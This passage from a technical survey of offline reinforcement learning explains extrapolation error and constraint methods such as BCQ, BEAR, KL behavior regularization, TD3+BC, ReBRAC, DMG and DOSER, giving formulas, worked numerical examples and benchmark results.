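Ostrovski and colleagues used their paired setup, which they call *tandem* learning, to test bootstrapping, the data and the network separately as possible causes.

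Their strongest test of bootstrapping again started from a copy of a trained agent. It replaced Q-learning with regression on the returns that the original agent had actually received, so no target contained another estimate. The network learned accurate values for the actions that the original agent usually took, but made substantial errors on the others. Even without bootstrapping, a policy that chose the action with the highest estimate collapsed as badly as before.

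In a test of the role of the data, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's when the active agent acted at random more often, although the active agent's own score also changed. Adding randomness to the game did not bring the scores closer. In this case, the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, which made the outcomes less predictable but did not add new kinds of actions to the data.

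The network also mattered. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so its poor performance was not due to too little training. On small control tasks, wider networks reduced the gap between the agents and deeper ones increased it. The network's effect was clearest when the passive agent used some of the active agent's layers. The more layers they shared, the better the passive agent did, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the final layer. The same data could therefore produce a good policy if the network's internal features came from an agent that had been able to act.

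### When generalization helps

Generalizing to unseen actions can also help. If the data contain drug doses of 4 and 6 units, a dose of 5 may be better than both, and a network can often estimate its value reasonably well. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods that avoid all unseen actions give up this advantage.

An unseen action is "nearby" if it lies within a set distance ε of some recorded action in the same state. A nearby action can be outside the convex hull of the recorded actions if it is just beyond the outermost one, and an action inside the hull may not be nearby if it is in the middle of a wide gap between two groups of recorded actions. Under certain smoothness conditions, a training step on a recorded action changes the estimate for a very close action almost as if the network had trained on that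 action directly. The difference between the two effects grows with the distance between the actions.

Small errors can still build up through bootstrapping, so their method, DMG, blends two maxima in its target:

target = r + γ · ( λ · max over nearby actions + (1 − λ) · max over recorded actions )

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Each backup multiplies errors from unseen actions by λγ instead of γ, while information about rewards still spreads at the full rate. If K is the steepest slope of the Q-function with respect to the action, the extra overestimation is at most λεKγ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and K = 10, this bound is 99 with λ = 1 and about 25 with λ = 0.25. The bound is useful only if K stays moderate, which training does not ensure.

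DMG's practical algorithm uses a KL penalty instead of enforcing the distance ε. The penalty favors high-value recorded actions but still allows the policy to choose others. DMG averaged 78.9 on 15 locomotion datasets and 73.2 on six AntMaze datasets, while the best scores among the nine methods compared with it were 69.4 and 65.4.

DMG's gains were largest where the data left room for improvement. Adding DMG to SQL, a method that learns only from recorded actions, raised its score on medium Hopper data from 75.5 to 97.7. On medium-expert Hopper data, which already contain very good actions, the score fell slightly, from 111.8 to 110.4.

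Performance was best with moderate values of both λ and the penalty, and a high λ made the estimates diverge in several runs. Mao and colleagues also point out that the method could be too cautious. If a network suits a task particularly well, its estimates may be accurate for all actions, and an algorithm without these restrictions could do better.

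## Choosing only among actions like the recorded ones

In the two-action example, Q-learning failed because its target used the value of b, an action missing from the dataset. The most direct remedy is to leave such actions out of the maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues call this *batch-constrained Q-learning*. For a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), it uses

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum covers only the actions that the dataset contains for s′

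In the example, this gives the correct value for a. The estimate for b no longer matters, because neither the backups nor the policy uses it.

### What the rule guarantees

A policy is *batch-constrained* if the dataset contains every state-action pair the policy would visit. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, a table of values has no extrapolation error for a policy under any rewards if and only if the policy is batch-constrained.

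Such a policy must never reach a state without recorded actions. The data therefore need to be *coherent*, meaning that every recorded next state is also the starting state of another recorded transition, unless the episode ended there. Complete episodes always meet this condition, but a random selection of single transitions usually does not.

With coherent data from a deterministic environment, the rule finds the best of all batch-constrained policies. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the recorded behavior. It can also combine parts of different episodes, because a route is batch-constrained as long as the dataset contains each of its steps.

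The guarantee fails in stochastic environments, where one record of an action is not enough to determine its average outcome. Suppose a patient could receive any of ten treatments. Each has a 50 percent chance of leading to recovery, worth 100, and otherwise leads to no improvement, worth 0. The dataset contains each treatment once. Every treatment has a true value of 50, but in 99.9 percent of such datasets at least one of the ten patients recovered, and the rule then values the patient's state at 100. The restriction does not prevent this error, because all ten treatments are in the data.

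### BCQ: sampling plausible actions

The tabular rule is of little use with continuous states and actions, because the exact next state usually occurs only once in the dataset and the maximum would cover a single action. The neural-network version, BCQ, therefore allows actions that resemble those recorded in similar states. It generates them with a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). The VAE's encoder network compresses a recorded state and action into a short random code, and its decoder network reconstructs the action from the code and the state. After training, BCQ feeds random codes to the decoder to obtain new actions, keeping every number in the code between −0.5 and 0.5 to avoid unusual ones.

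To compute a target, BCQ takes four steps in the next state s′:

1. The VAE proposes n actions, ten by default.
2. A small network shifts each action by at most Φ in each dimension, toward higher estimated values. Without these shifts, BCQ might need a very large number of samples to find a good action.
3. Two Q-functions evaluate each shifted action, and BCQ computes a weighted score: λ × the lower estimate + (1 − λ) × the higher one.
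4. The target is r plus γ times the highest score.

The weight λ is 0.75 by default, so an action scores below the average of its two estimates when the Q-functions disagree. If they estimate one action's value at 30 and 40, its score is 32.5. Another action with estimates of 34 and 36 has the same average but scores 34.5. Disagreement often indicates an unfamiliar state, so this penalty also steers the policy toward states that the data cover.

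The settings n and Φ determine how far BCQ can depart from imitation. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it executes whatever action the VAE proposes, which is behavior cloning. As n grows and Φ approaches the full range of actions, it becomes ordinary Q-learning. On expert data, a larger Φ lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the three tasks in which DDPG had failed, and on a fourth with imperfect demonstrations. For the fourth, an expert recorded 100,000 transitions but chose a random action 30 percent of the time and added heavy noise to its other actions. BCQ matched or outperformed the behavior policy in all four tasks with the same settings, and its value estimates remained stable. Behavior cloning outperformed BCQ only on the clean expert data. On the imperfect demonstrations, cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning both did poorly,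 while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy expert.

The same researchers also tried working without a generative model. They trained 4 or 10 Q-functions and a policy that chose the actions on which the Q-functions agreed most. This stabilized the values, but the policy did not keep to the expert's actions and performed worse than BCQ.

Games with few possible actions need no sampling. For their Atari benchmark, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probability of each action under the behavior policy. Their version of BCQ allows an action only if its probability is more than τ times that of the most likely action. They set τ to 0.3, between Q-learning at 0 and imitation at 1. In a state where clinicians start vasopressin with probability 0.1 and wait with probability 0.9, the ratio is 0.11, which is below 0.3, so this version would always wait.

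BCQ outperformed all the other methods in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the agent that had collected the data when that agent took no random actions. The researchers describe this as closer to robust imitation than to true offline reinforcement learning.

### Restricting which actions, not how often

Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ's constraint is too strict. They distinguish two kinds of constraint. A *distribution constraint* keeps the learned policy's probabilities close to those of the behavior policy. A *support constraint* forbids only actions that the behavior policy takes with probability below a small threshold ε, and lets the learned policy choose freely among the others.

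Suppose the behavior policy chooses among ten actions with equal probability, and only one is good. A policy that always chooses the good action has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.1) = ln 10, or about 2.30, from the behavior policy. With a divergence limit of 0.51, the learned policy could choose the good action only half the time and would have to spread the other half over the nine bad ones. A support constraint with ε below 0.1 allows the learned policy to always choose the good action. The dataset contains many examples of that action, so there is no obvious reason to distrust its estimated value.

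Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this point in *ReFORM*. Any finite limit on the KL divergence keeps a policy within the support, but policies within the support can have an arbitrarily large divergence. Their proof counts every action with a probability above zero as part of the support. A Gaussian gives every action some probability, so if one stands in for the behavior policy, staying within the support rules out no actions.

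They also show that a limit on the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one policy into the other, does not enforce a support constraint. A policy can still take some actions just beyond the edge of the data, however tight the limit is. *LASER* (2026) also argues for a support constraint on the grounds that distance penalties may either fail to prevent unseen actions or limit improvement.

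The argument for support constraints assumes that value estimates are about equally reliable for all actions above the threshold. Kumar and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for flexible networks. But because of training mismatch, the estimates may be much less accurate for rare actions than for common ones. Kumar and colleagues tried giving rare actions more weight and found little benefit.

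### Coverage against suboptimality

A stricter constraint reduces extrapolation error but may exclude the best policy. Kumar and colleagues express this tradeoff as a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Let Π be the set of policies that the backups may use. Leaving aside a constant factor, the average shortfall is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² · C(Π) · δ + 1/(1 − γ) · α(Π)

Here δ is the average error of a single backup over the recorded states, for whichever policy in Π makes it largest. C(Π) is the *concentrability coefficient*, which measures how far the policies in Π can move away from the recorded states. It is 1 if Π contains only the behavior policy, and can be infinite if Π contains policies that reach states missing from the data. α(Π) is the largest loss the restriction can cause in a single backup. Adding policies to Π can increase C(Π) but reduce α(Π).

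For γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the average backup error by 9,900 and the loss from restricting the policy by 100. Even with C(Π) = 1, an average backup error of 0.01 adds as much to the bound as a restriction that lowers the value by 0.99 per backup. This is a worst case, but it suggests why strict constraints can help on long tasks.

In the grid world from the same paper, backups that could use any action with enough support were a compromise between unrestricted backups and backups limited to the behavior policy's own actions. The errors stayed mostly in the rarely visited part of the grid, and the restriction did little harm.

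Kumar and colleagues also derive a bound on C(Π) for support constraints. The bound is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest state that an allowed policy can reach, so a single rare state can make it useless.

In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) built two small environments to show that rare states also cause failures. The tabular versions of BCQ and BEAR, the support-constrained method from Kumar and colleagues, check only how probable an action is in its state. If a state occurs once in the dataset, its only recorded action has an estimated probability of 1 and passes any threshold, although the action's estimated value depends on a single observation. In one environment, the earlier methods at first failed more often as the dataset grew, because rare events began to appear in it, and they recovered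 only when the dataset was very large.

Liu and colleagues instead require each state-action pair to be frequent enough in the data. For every other pair, their backups use a value of 0, the lowest possible return in their setting. With a threshold equivalent to ten records, this method found the best policy in both environments. In larger problems, it needs an estimate of how common each pair is, which is harder to learn than the probability of an action in a given state.

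### BEAR and its kernel constraint

BEAR, short for bootstrapping error accumulation reduction, is an actor-critic method. Its actor maximizes the estimated value under a limit on the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, between its own actions and those of the behavior policy. The MMD can be computed from samples alone:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 · average k(x, y) + average k(y, y′)

The actions x and x′ come from the actor, and y and y′ come from the behavior policy. The kernel k measures how similar two actions are. Kumar and colleagues mostly used exp(−|x − y|/σ), which is 1 for identical actions and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows.

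With unlimited samples, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so limiting it would be a distribution constraint. BEAR therefore relies on very few samples. Four or five actions show roughly where a distribution lies but little about its shape. In simulations with small samples, the MMD between a Gaussian and a uniform distribution over the Gaussian's range was about as low as the MMD between two samples from the Gaussian. The MMD increased when the uniform distribution extended further. In training, BEAR did slightly better with 4 samples than with 10.

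BEAR's limit on MMD only approximates a support constraint. If the recorded actions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a policy that always chooses 1 has an exact MMD of about 0.35 with σ = 10, while BEAR's limit is 0.05 on average over states. BEAR can therefore still penalize a policy for always choosing one well-recorded action, particularly one at the edge of the data. Kumar and colleagues leave a theoretically sound way to match supports in many dimensions to future research.

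The researchers tested BEAR on a million transitions each from random, partly trained and near-optimal policies. On the data from partly trained policies, BEAR outperformed both BCQ and TD3 by large margins, while BCQ often performed about as well as behavior cloning. BEAR also did better than the average performance in the random data and matched the near-optimal policy. When they replaced the MMD with a KL constraint, the value estimates often diverged. Careful tuning prevented this, but the results on Hopper and Walker2d were still worse than with the MMD. On HalfCheetah, the KL version sometimes learned faster. BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long training runs.

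Results on D4RL are less favorable to BEAR. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for six expert and random locomotion datasets. BEAR averaged 45.5, below BCQ at 53.4 and behavior cloning at 53.2. Much of the gap with BCQ comes from expert Hopper data, where BEAR scored 54.6 and BCQ 109.0. Neither method scored above 13 on the three random datasets. BEAR's looser constraint thus did not reliably lead to better policies.

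### When the model of behavior is wrong

BCQ chooses among actions that its VAE generates. BEAR also needs a model of the behavior policy, because the dataset rarely contains several actions for the same state. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the recorded actions and draws its comparison samples from that distribution. If the model is wrong, either method can treat an unseen action as similar to the recorded ones when it isn't.

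Suppose half the doctors in a hospital give 2 units of a drug and the other half give 6. A Gaussian fitted to these doses peaks at 4, a dose that nobody gave. The constraint would draw the policy toward an unseen action.

Small errors in the generative model can have large effects because the policy picks the highest-valued of several sampled actions. Suppose 1 percent of the actions that a VAE generates are unlike anything in the data, and the Q-function overestimates all of them. A policy that executes a single sample will take such an action 1 percent of the time. If it chooses the highest-valued of ten samples, it will do so about 10 percent of the time, and with a hundred samples, about 63 percent. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected a problem of this kind when BCQ's values became unstable in some long HalfCheetah runs after small changes to the algorithm's settings.

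A more flexible model does not necessarily solve the problem. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) compared a Gaussian model with a VAE on nine locomotion datasets. The VAE's probability estimates for recorded actions were more sharply concentrated. But it did not consistently give a low enough probability to actions that had been perturbed until they were clearly unlike the data, and this weakened the constraint.

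ReFORM builds the constraint into the policy. It first trains a *flow model*, a network that gradually transforms random noise into an action, to imitate the data, using only noise from inside a ball of fixed size. A second network then learns which noise from this ball the flow model will turn into high-value actions. The policy can therefore produce only actions that the flow model could have produced, and no penalty needs tuning. Using the same settings for all 40 tasks, ReFORM did better overall than other flow-based methods whose settings the researchers had tuned by hand. However, its guarantee applies to the support of the flow model, which only approximates that of the behavior policy.

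### DOSER: separating harmful from beneficial actions

*Beyond Penalization* also introduces DOSER, which uses a different kind of model to detect unseen actions and does not reject all of them. DOSER tries to assess an unseen action's quality by predicting where the action would lead. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the usual view that a support constraint is the least restrictive option, because nobody can reliably assess the quality of actions outside the support.

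DOSER's detector is a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from data. DOSER adds noise to a proposed action, has the network restore it, and measures the distance between the original and restored actions. The network learned from recorded actions, so it usually restores similar ones well and others badly. DOSER treats an action as unseen if this distance exceeds a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the distances for actions in the dataset.

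In a simple navigation task, this error separated familiar from unfamiliar actions more clearly than a VAE's reconstruction error or two measures of model uncertainty. Wang and colleagues also added noise to 5,000 recorded locomotion actions and counted how many the detector flagged. At a noise scale of 5, which is more than the whole range of allowed actions, it flagged all of them. It flagged 97 percent at a scale of 1, but only 58 percent at 0.5. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of the original actions. The detector is weakest for actions just outside the data, although some of its misses may not be mistakes, because mildly perturbed actions can still be close to recorded ones.

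When DOSER flags an action, a learned model of the environment predicts the next state, and a second diffusion model checks whether that state resembles those in the dataset. DOSER also samples ten familiar actions, selects the one with the highest estimated value, and predicts its next state. It classifies the flagged action as beneficial if the action's next state is familiar and has at least as high a value as the next state of the best familiar action, and as harmful otherwise.

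Training pushes the value of a harmful action toward the lowest possible return. For a beneficial action, the target is

0.9 · ( Q(s, best familiar action) + V(next state of the unseen action) − V(next state of the best familiar action) )

Suppose the best familiar action has a value of 40, and the estimated value V of the next state is 48 after the unseen action and 38 after the familiar one. The difference is 10, so the target for the unseen action is 0.9 × (40 + 10) = 45, and the policy will come to prefer that action. If the state after the unseen action had a value of only 42, the target would be 39.6, and the familiar action would keep a slight advantage. DOSER compares the next states without counting the immediate reward, so it can classify an action as beneficial even if a low immediate reward outweighs the gain from reaching a better state.

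DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 93.0 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Its lead was larger on two tasks in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, 83.6 to 72.7, though results varied considerably between runs. On random HalfCheetah and Hopper data, it scored 32.8 and 31.2, while BCQ and BEAR scored below 8. The thresholds and penalty strength differed between datasets.

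Most of DOSER's performance on the nine locomotion datasets does not depend on sorting unseen actions into beneficial and harmful ones. A version that penalized all unseen actions equally averaged 91.6. Wang and colleagues report that the actions DOSER classified as beneficial had higher estimated values than those it classified as harmful. This is weak evidence that the classification is correct, because training raises the estimated values of the first group and lowers those of the second.

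The sorting also depends on the model of the environment, which has to predict the results of actions missing from its training data. When the researchers used versions of this model from early in its training, performance fell. On one HalfCheetah dataset, it could fall below that of the variant that penalized every unseen action.

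## Penalizing distance from the policy that collected the data

BCQ and support constraints divide actions into allowed and forbidden ones. An algorithm can instead let the policy choose any action, but subtract a penalty that grows with its distance from the behavior policy μ. In each state s, the learned policy π then maximizes

average of Q(s, a) over π's actions − β · D(π, μ)

D measures how far apart the two policies are, for example with the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called *behavior regularization*. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary actor update, and a very large β amounts to imitating the policy that collected the data.

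### The exact solution for a KL penalty

With the KL divergence, the objective becomes

Σ π(a | s) · ( Q(s, a) − β · ln( π(a | s) / μ(a | s) ) )

To find the best policy, define

π*(a | s) = μ(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a)/β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of μ(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a)/β ) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = β · ln( π*(a | s) / μ(a | s) ) + β · ln Z(s). After substituting this into the objective, μ cancels and what remains is

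β · ln Z(s) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second term is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the solution. It is the behavior policy with each action's probability multiplied by the exponential of the action's value divided by β, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Only differences between values matter, because adding the same amount to every action's value multiplies both the numerator and Z(s) by the same factor.

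Suppose clinicians start vasopressin with probability 0.1 in some state, and the Q-function assigns 40 to starting and 30 to waiting. The solution starts the drug with probability 0.23 if β is 10, 0.45 if β is 5, and 0.94 if β is 2.

Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, an action that the behavior policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its estimated value. The penalty protects less against overestimates of rare actions. If the behavior policy takes an action once in a thousand times, overestimating its value by about 6.9β relative to the other actions is enough to raise its probability to one half. For an action taken once in a million times, the required overestimate is 13.8β, only twice as much. A KL penalty can therefore limit the effect of moderate errors, but value estimates that keep growing will eventually outweigh it for any fixed β.

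Advantage-weighted regression uses the same formula to decide how strongly to imitate each recorded action. Developers also use this objective to fine-tune language models, with a frozen reference model in place of μ.

### In the policy update or in the value target

The penalty can also enter the critic's target:

target = r + γ · ( Q(s′, a′) − β · D(π, μ) ), with the divergence measured in s′

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) calls a method *value penalty* if it has the penalty term in both the critic's and the actor's updates, and *policy regularization* if it has the term only in the actor's. Policy regularization penalizes an action only for how unusual it is in the current state. With a value penalty, backups also carry future penalties to earlier states, so the policy tends to avoid situations in which it would later have to depart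 from the data.

The drawback is that the Q-function no longer estimates the return alone. A policy that always picks one of ten equally common actions has a divergence of 2.30 at every step. With β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the future penalties lower its Q-values by about 228, even if the original estimates were accurate. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put a squared distance from the recorded action into the target. They show that strengthening this constraint widens the gap between learned and true values, and argue for keeping it mild.

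Wu and his coauthors built BRAC (behavior regularized actor-critic) to compare such design choices one at a time. They used four simulated robots and five datasets for each, collected by running a partly trained policy with different amounts of added noise. They tuned each variant separately over six actor learning rates and five penalty strengths, because both settings had large effects.

The value penalty did slightly better in most cases but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. The KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance and BEAR's MMD all produced policies much better than the behavior policy, and none was consistently better than the others. This is evidence against Kumar and colleagues' argument that a method should match the support of the data rather than its probabilities. Wu and colleagues suggest that noise in these tasks mostly increases the variety of states rather than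 the variety of actions within one state, in which case the two kinds of constraint would have similar effects. They expect the distinction to matter more in problems with few states.

They also found that BEAR did not work quite as intended. It raises the weight of its penalty whenever the policy exceeds the MMD limit. The policy almost always exceeded the recommended limit, so the weight kept rising throughout training and BEAR in effect applied a large penalty. A fixed weight gave modestly but consistently better results.

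Different tuning could easily have reversed some of these findings. The KL divergence appeared to be worse than MMD when both used settings chosen for MMD, but the difference disappeared when the settings were chosen for the KL divergence.

*BRAC+* (2021) shows mathematically that even with a penalty on the policy, value estimates can diverge under mild assumptions. To address this, it adds a gradient penalty to the critic's training, and it outperformed earlier behavior-regularized methods by 40 to 87 percent.

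### TD3+BC: one added term

Computing a KL divergence or an MMD usually requires a model of the behavior policy, which can be wrong. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by comparing the policy's action directly with the recorded one. They start from TD3, whose actor outputs a single action π(s) for each state, and change its objective to

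( α / average |Q| ) · Q(s, π(s)) − ( π(s) − a )²

where a is the recorded action. The second term is the usual loss for behavior cloning, so the method is called TD3+BC. A larger α makes the penalty relatively weaker.

Dividing by the average size of the Q-values lets the same α work across tasks. If actions range from −1 to 1, the squared distance is at most 4, but Q-values may be around 10 in one task and 10,000 in another. If the average is 100 and α has its default value of 2.5, the weight on the Q-function is 0.025. Moving 0.5 away from the recorded action adds a penalty of 0.25, so it improves the objective only if the estimated value rises by more than 10, or a tenth of the average. Multiplying all rewards by a thousand would leave this tradeoff unchanged.

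The normalization does not correct for a constant added to every reward. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises all values by 100 when the discount factor is 0.99. In the example, this would double the average and halve the weight on the Q-function, although the best policy would stay the same.

The only other change to TD3 rescales each state feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. TD3+BC averaged 65.3 on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, against 39.7 for behavior cloning, 51.0 for CQL and 65.0 for Fisher-BRC, a more complicated method. It trained in 39 minutes, while CQL took more than four hours. The version of BRAC with only an actor penalty averaged 18.9. On expert data for the three bodies, it scored 3.8, 6.6 and −0.2, while behavior cloning scored 105.2, 111.5 and 56.0. Fujimoto and Gu took the BRAC scores from earlier publications, so differences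 in tuning may partly explain why BRAC scored lower.

All the offline methods that Fujimoto and Gu tested were unstable in ways that average scores don't show. A finished policy's worst episode out of ten was often far below its average, and its performance depended on exactly when training stopped. Policies that TD3 had learned online were much steadier. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies generalize poorly to states missing from the data.

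### ReBRAC: the same penalty with better networks

In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) asked how much TD3+BC would gain from details that later methods had adopted. Their version, ReBRAC, has three hidden layers instead of two and layer normalization in the critic. It uses larger training batches on locomotion tasks and a discount factor of 0.999 on AntMaze. It puts a squared-distance penalty in the critic's target as well as in the actor's update, with a separate strength for each.

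With both methods tuned in the same way, ReBRAC raised the average score from 70.3 to 81.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, from 28.7 to 76.8 on six AntMaze datasets, and from 49.9 to 58.6 on 12 robot-hand datasets.

Removing one component at a time shows where the gains come from. The full method averaged 72.2 in this test, but only 11.4 without the actor penalty and 38.0 without layer normalization. Without the critic penalty it still reached 71.5, so once the actor stays close to the data, a second penalty in the target adds almost nothing. The higher discount factor was essential on AntMaze, where the score was only 21.0 with the usual 0.99. At that discount factor, the reward for reaching a goal 500 steps away counts for 0.7 percent of its value, compared with 61 percent at 0.999.

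The actor penalty is therefore necessary, but most of the improvement over TD3+BC has other causes. Tarasov and colleagues also added the changes to TD3+BC one at a time, and no single change came close to the combined result.

### What happens as the penalty weakens

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, measured how the performance of TD3+BC depends on the strength of its penalty. They trained it on nine D4RL locomotion datasets with 18 values of α from 0.1 to 80, where a larger α means a weaker penalty. The mean score was 66.6 for α up to 3, 41.9 for α above 3 and up to 20, and 19.3 for α above 20. In that last range, two thirds of the combinations of dataset and α scored below 20.

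Their alternative is *multi-step proximal policy improvement*, which divides one large departure from the data into several smaller ones. With four steps, the algorithm trains four actors at once. The first stays close to the recorded actions, with α/4 in place of α. Each later actor stays close to the current actions of the one before it. All four use the same critic, whose targets contain only the first actor's actions. After training, the algorithm uses only the fourth actor.

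| Mean score | α up to 3 | α above 3, up to 20 | α above 20, up to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (TD3+BC) | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
| Two steps | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| Three steps | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 |
| Four steps | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 |

Several small steps can end somewhere that no single step can reach. Suppose we want to minimize ½(x² + 2y²) starting from (1, 1), and each step of size h minimizes this function plus 1/(2h) times the squared distance moved. Two steps of size 1 lead to (1/4, 1/9). A single step must have size 3 to reach x = 1/4, and it ends at y = 1/7.

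It is less clear that this explains the scores. The first of the four actors is in effect ordinary TD3+BC with a penalty four times as strong, and it already averaged 70.4 in the middle range. About three quarters of the gain over TD3+BC comes from this stronger penalty, which also keeps the actions in the critic's targets closer to the data. The other three actors added 9.1 points, but the 95 percent interval runs from −5.4 to 23.6. For α between 24 and 40, they added nothing on average.

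Choi and colleagues also ran a control in which the last three actors all stayed close to the first one. It averaged 0.7 points more than the re-anchored chain. Re-anchoring raised the score by 24.9 points on medium Hopper data and lowered it by 32.8 on expert HalfCheetah data.

The researchers set the boundaries of the three ranges after seeing the results. In a fairer comparison, they chose the best α for each method on two of the simulated bodies and tested it on the third. Four steps then averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC 74.8, with a gain on Hopper, a smaller gain on Walker2d and a loss on HalfCheetah. The chain therefore helps mainly when the penalty is too weak. This is still useful offline, where nobody can try several settings to find the best.

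### When the recorded behavior is poor

A strong penalty has a serious drawback if the behavior policy is bad, because it keeps the learned policy bad too. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* states this objection as a theorem. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the KL divergence from the behavior policy is at most 2ε, then

return of π ≤ return of μ + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √ε

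The limit applies even if the dataset contains the best action in every state, but the bound is very loose. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor before √ε is 20,000, and no policy can have a return above 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless the permitted divergence is below about 0.00005.

The earlier example of ten equally common actions makes the objection more convincing. With a divergence limit of 0.51, the policy could choose the only good action half the time, so in a maze that requires 20 such choices in a row, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. Results on random data also suggest that the penalty can limit a policy's performance. TD3+BC scored 10.2 on random HalfCheetah data with its default setting and 30.9 after Tarasov and colleagues tuned it, although the two experiments may also differ in other ways.

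The penalty in TD3+BC, averaged over the recorded actions in a state, equals the squared distance from their mean plus a constant. In the hospital where half the doctors give 2 units of a drug and half give 6, it pulls the policy toward 4, a dose that no doctor gives, as the fitted Gaussian did. *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives more weight to recorded actions near the policy's current choice. If the policy currently gives 5 units, the dose of 6 gets a weight of 0.9 and the dose of 2 a weight of 0.1. The method then pulls the policy toward the weighted median, which is 6 in this case.

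This raised the average score on nine locomotion datasets from 75.3 for TD3+BC to 90.3, about the same as the 90.1 achieved by an earlier method that also favors nearby recorded actions. The weights depend on distance, not value, so a policy that starts near the worse group of actions may stay there.

Other methods adjust the strength of the constraint. Like DMG, *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning* allows actions near a recorded one, but it permits a larger distance around recorded actions that are worse than average for their state. The policy can then search more widely around poor actions while staying close to good ones.

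*Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead learns α during TD3+BC training. After a trial update of the actor, the algorithm adjusts α to improve the balance between value and imitation, but penalizes sudden changes in either. With one configuration for 39 datasets, the method improved on its baseline by 35 percent on average. Tan and colleagues report that methods tuned for each dataset, including ReBRAC, can perform much worse with a single configuration.

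*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* changes the kind of constraint as well as its strength. It generalizes the KL solution by raising the behavior policy's probabilities to a power k:

π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s)ᵏ · exp( Q(s, a)/β )

With k = 1, this is the KL solution. Setting k = 0 ignores the behavior policy's probabilities but still forbids actions outside its support. A large k makes the policy choose the most common actions almost regardless of their value. In the vasopressin example with β = 10, the policy starts the drug with probability 0.73 for k = 0, 0.23 for k = 1 and 0.03 for k = 2.

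During training, the algorithm raises k when the policy's actions are too improbable under a model of the behavior policy, and lowers it when they are more probable than necessary. Someone still has to choose the probability threshold. The right choice depends on how far the Q-function can be trusted, which cannot be determined from the probabilities of the recorded actions.

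## Learning values from recorded actions only

BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC limit which unseen actions enter the value targets, but some still do. A stricter approach trains the Q-function without evaluating any unseen action at all. The simplest version uses the action that the behavior policy actually took next:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the recorded next action

The SARSA target is named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Both state-action pairs in this sequence come from the dataset, so training corrects both value estimates directly. The drawback is that the Q-function describes the behavior policy, including all its mistakes.

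### Improving the policy once

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed that a one-step method can be enough. It learns the behavior policy's Q-function and uses it to improve the policy only once. This improvement still needs a restriction, such as a KL penalty, because the Q-function can overrate unseen actions.

The researchers compared the one-step method with the usual iterative actor-critic approach, using their own code and the same type of KL penalty for both. They tuned the penalty's strength separately for each method, with access to the simulator. On the three medium locomotion datasets, the one-step method averaged 74.8 and the iterative method 59.0. On random data, the iterative method did better, scoring 10.4 to the one-step method's 6.9.

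They give two reasons why repeated improvement can do harm. As the policy moves away from the data, fewer records are relevant to it, so its value becomes harder to estimate even with a fresh dataset. The other reason, which they call *iterative error exploitation*, comes from using the same dataset again and again. Let ε(s, a) be the error that the dataset causes in a backup, positive for an overestimate, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same for every policy. The learned value is then

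Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + E( ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + … )

where the sum follows the states and actions that the policy visits. The errors act like extra rewards. Each improvement moves the policy toward actions with positive errors, the next evaluation carries those errors back to earlier states, and the next improvement pursues them further. The one-step method stops before this happens, and the behavior policy it evaluates mostly visits pairs with small errors.

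A grid world illustrates the effect. One state gives a reward of 1, while many others give random rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A single recorded reward from one of these bad states has a 6.7 percent chance of exceeding 1, so a few are likely to look better than the good state. In the run that Brandfonbrener and colleagues show, the policy was best after the first improvement step and got worse with further steps.

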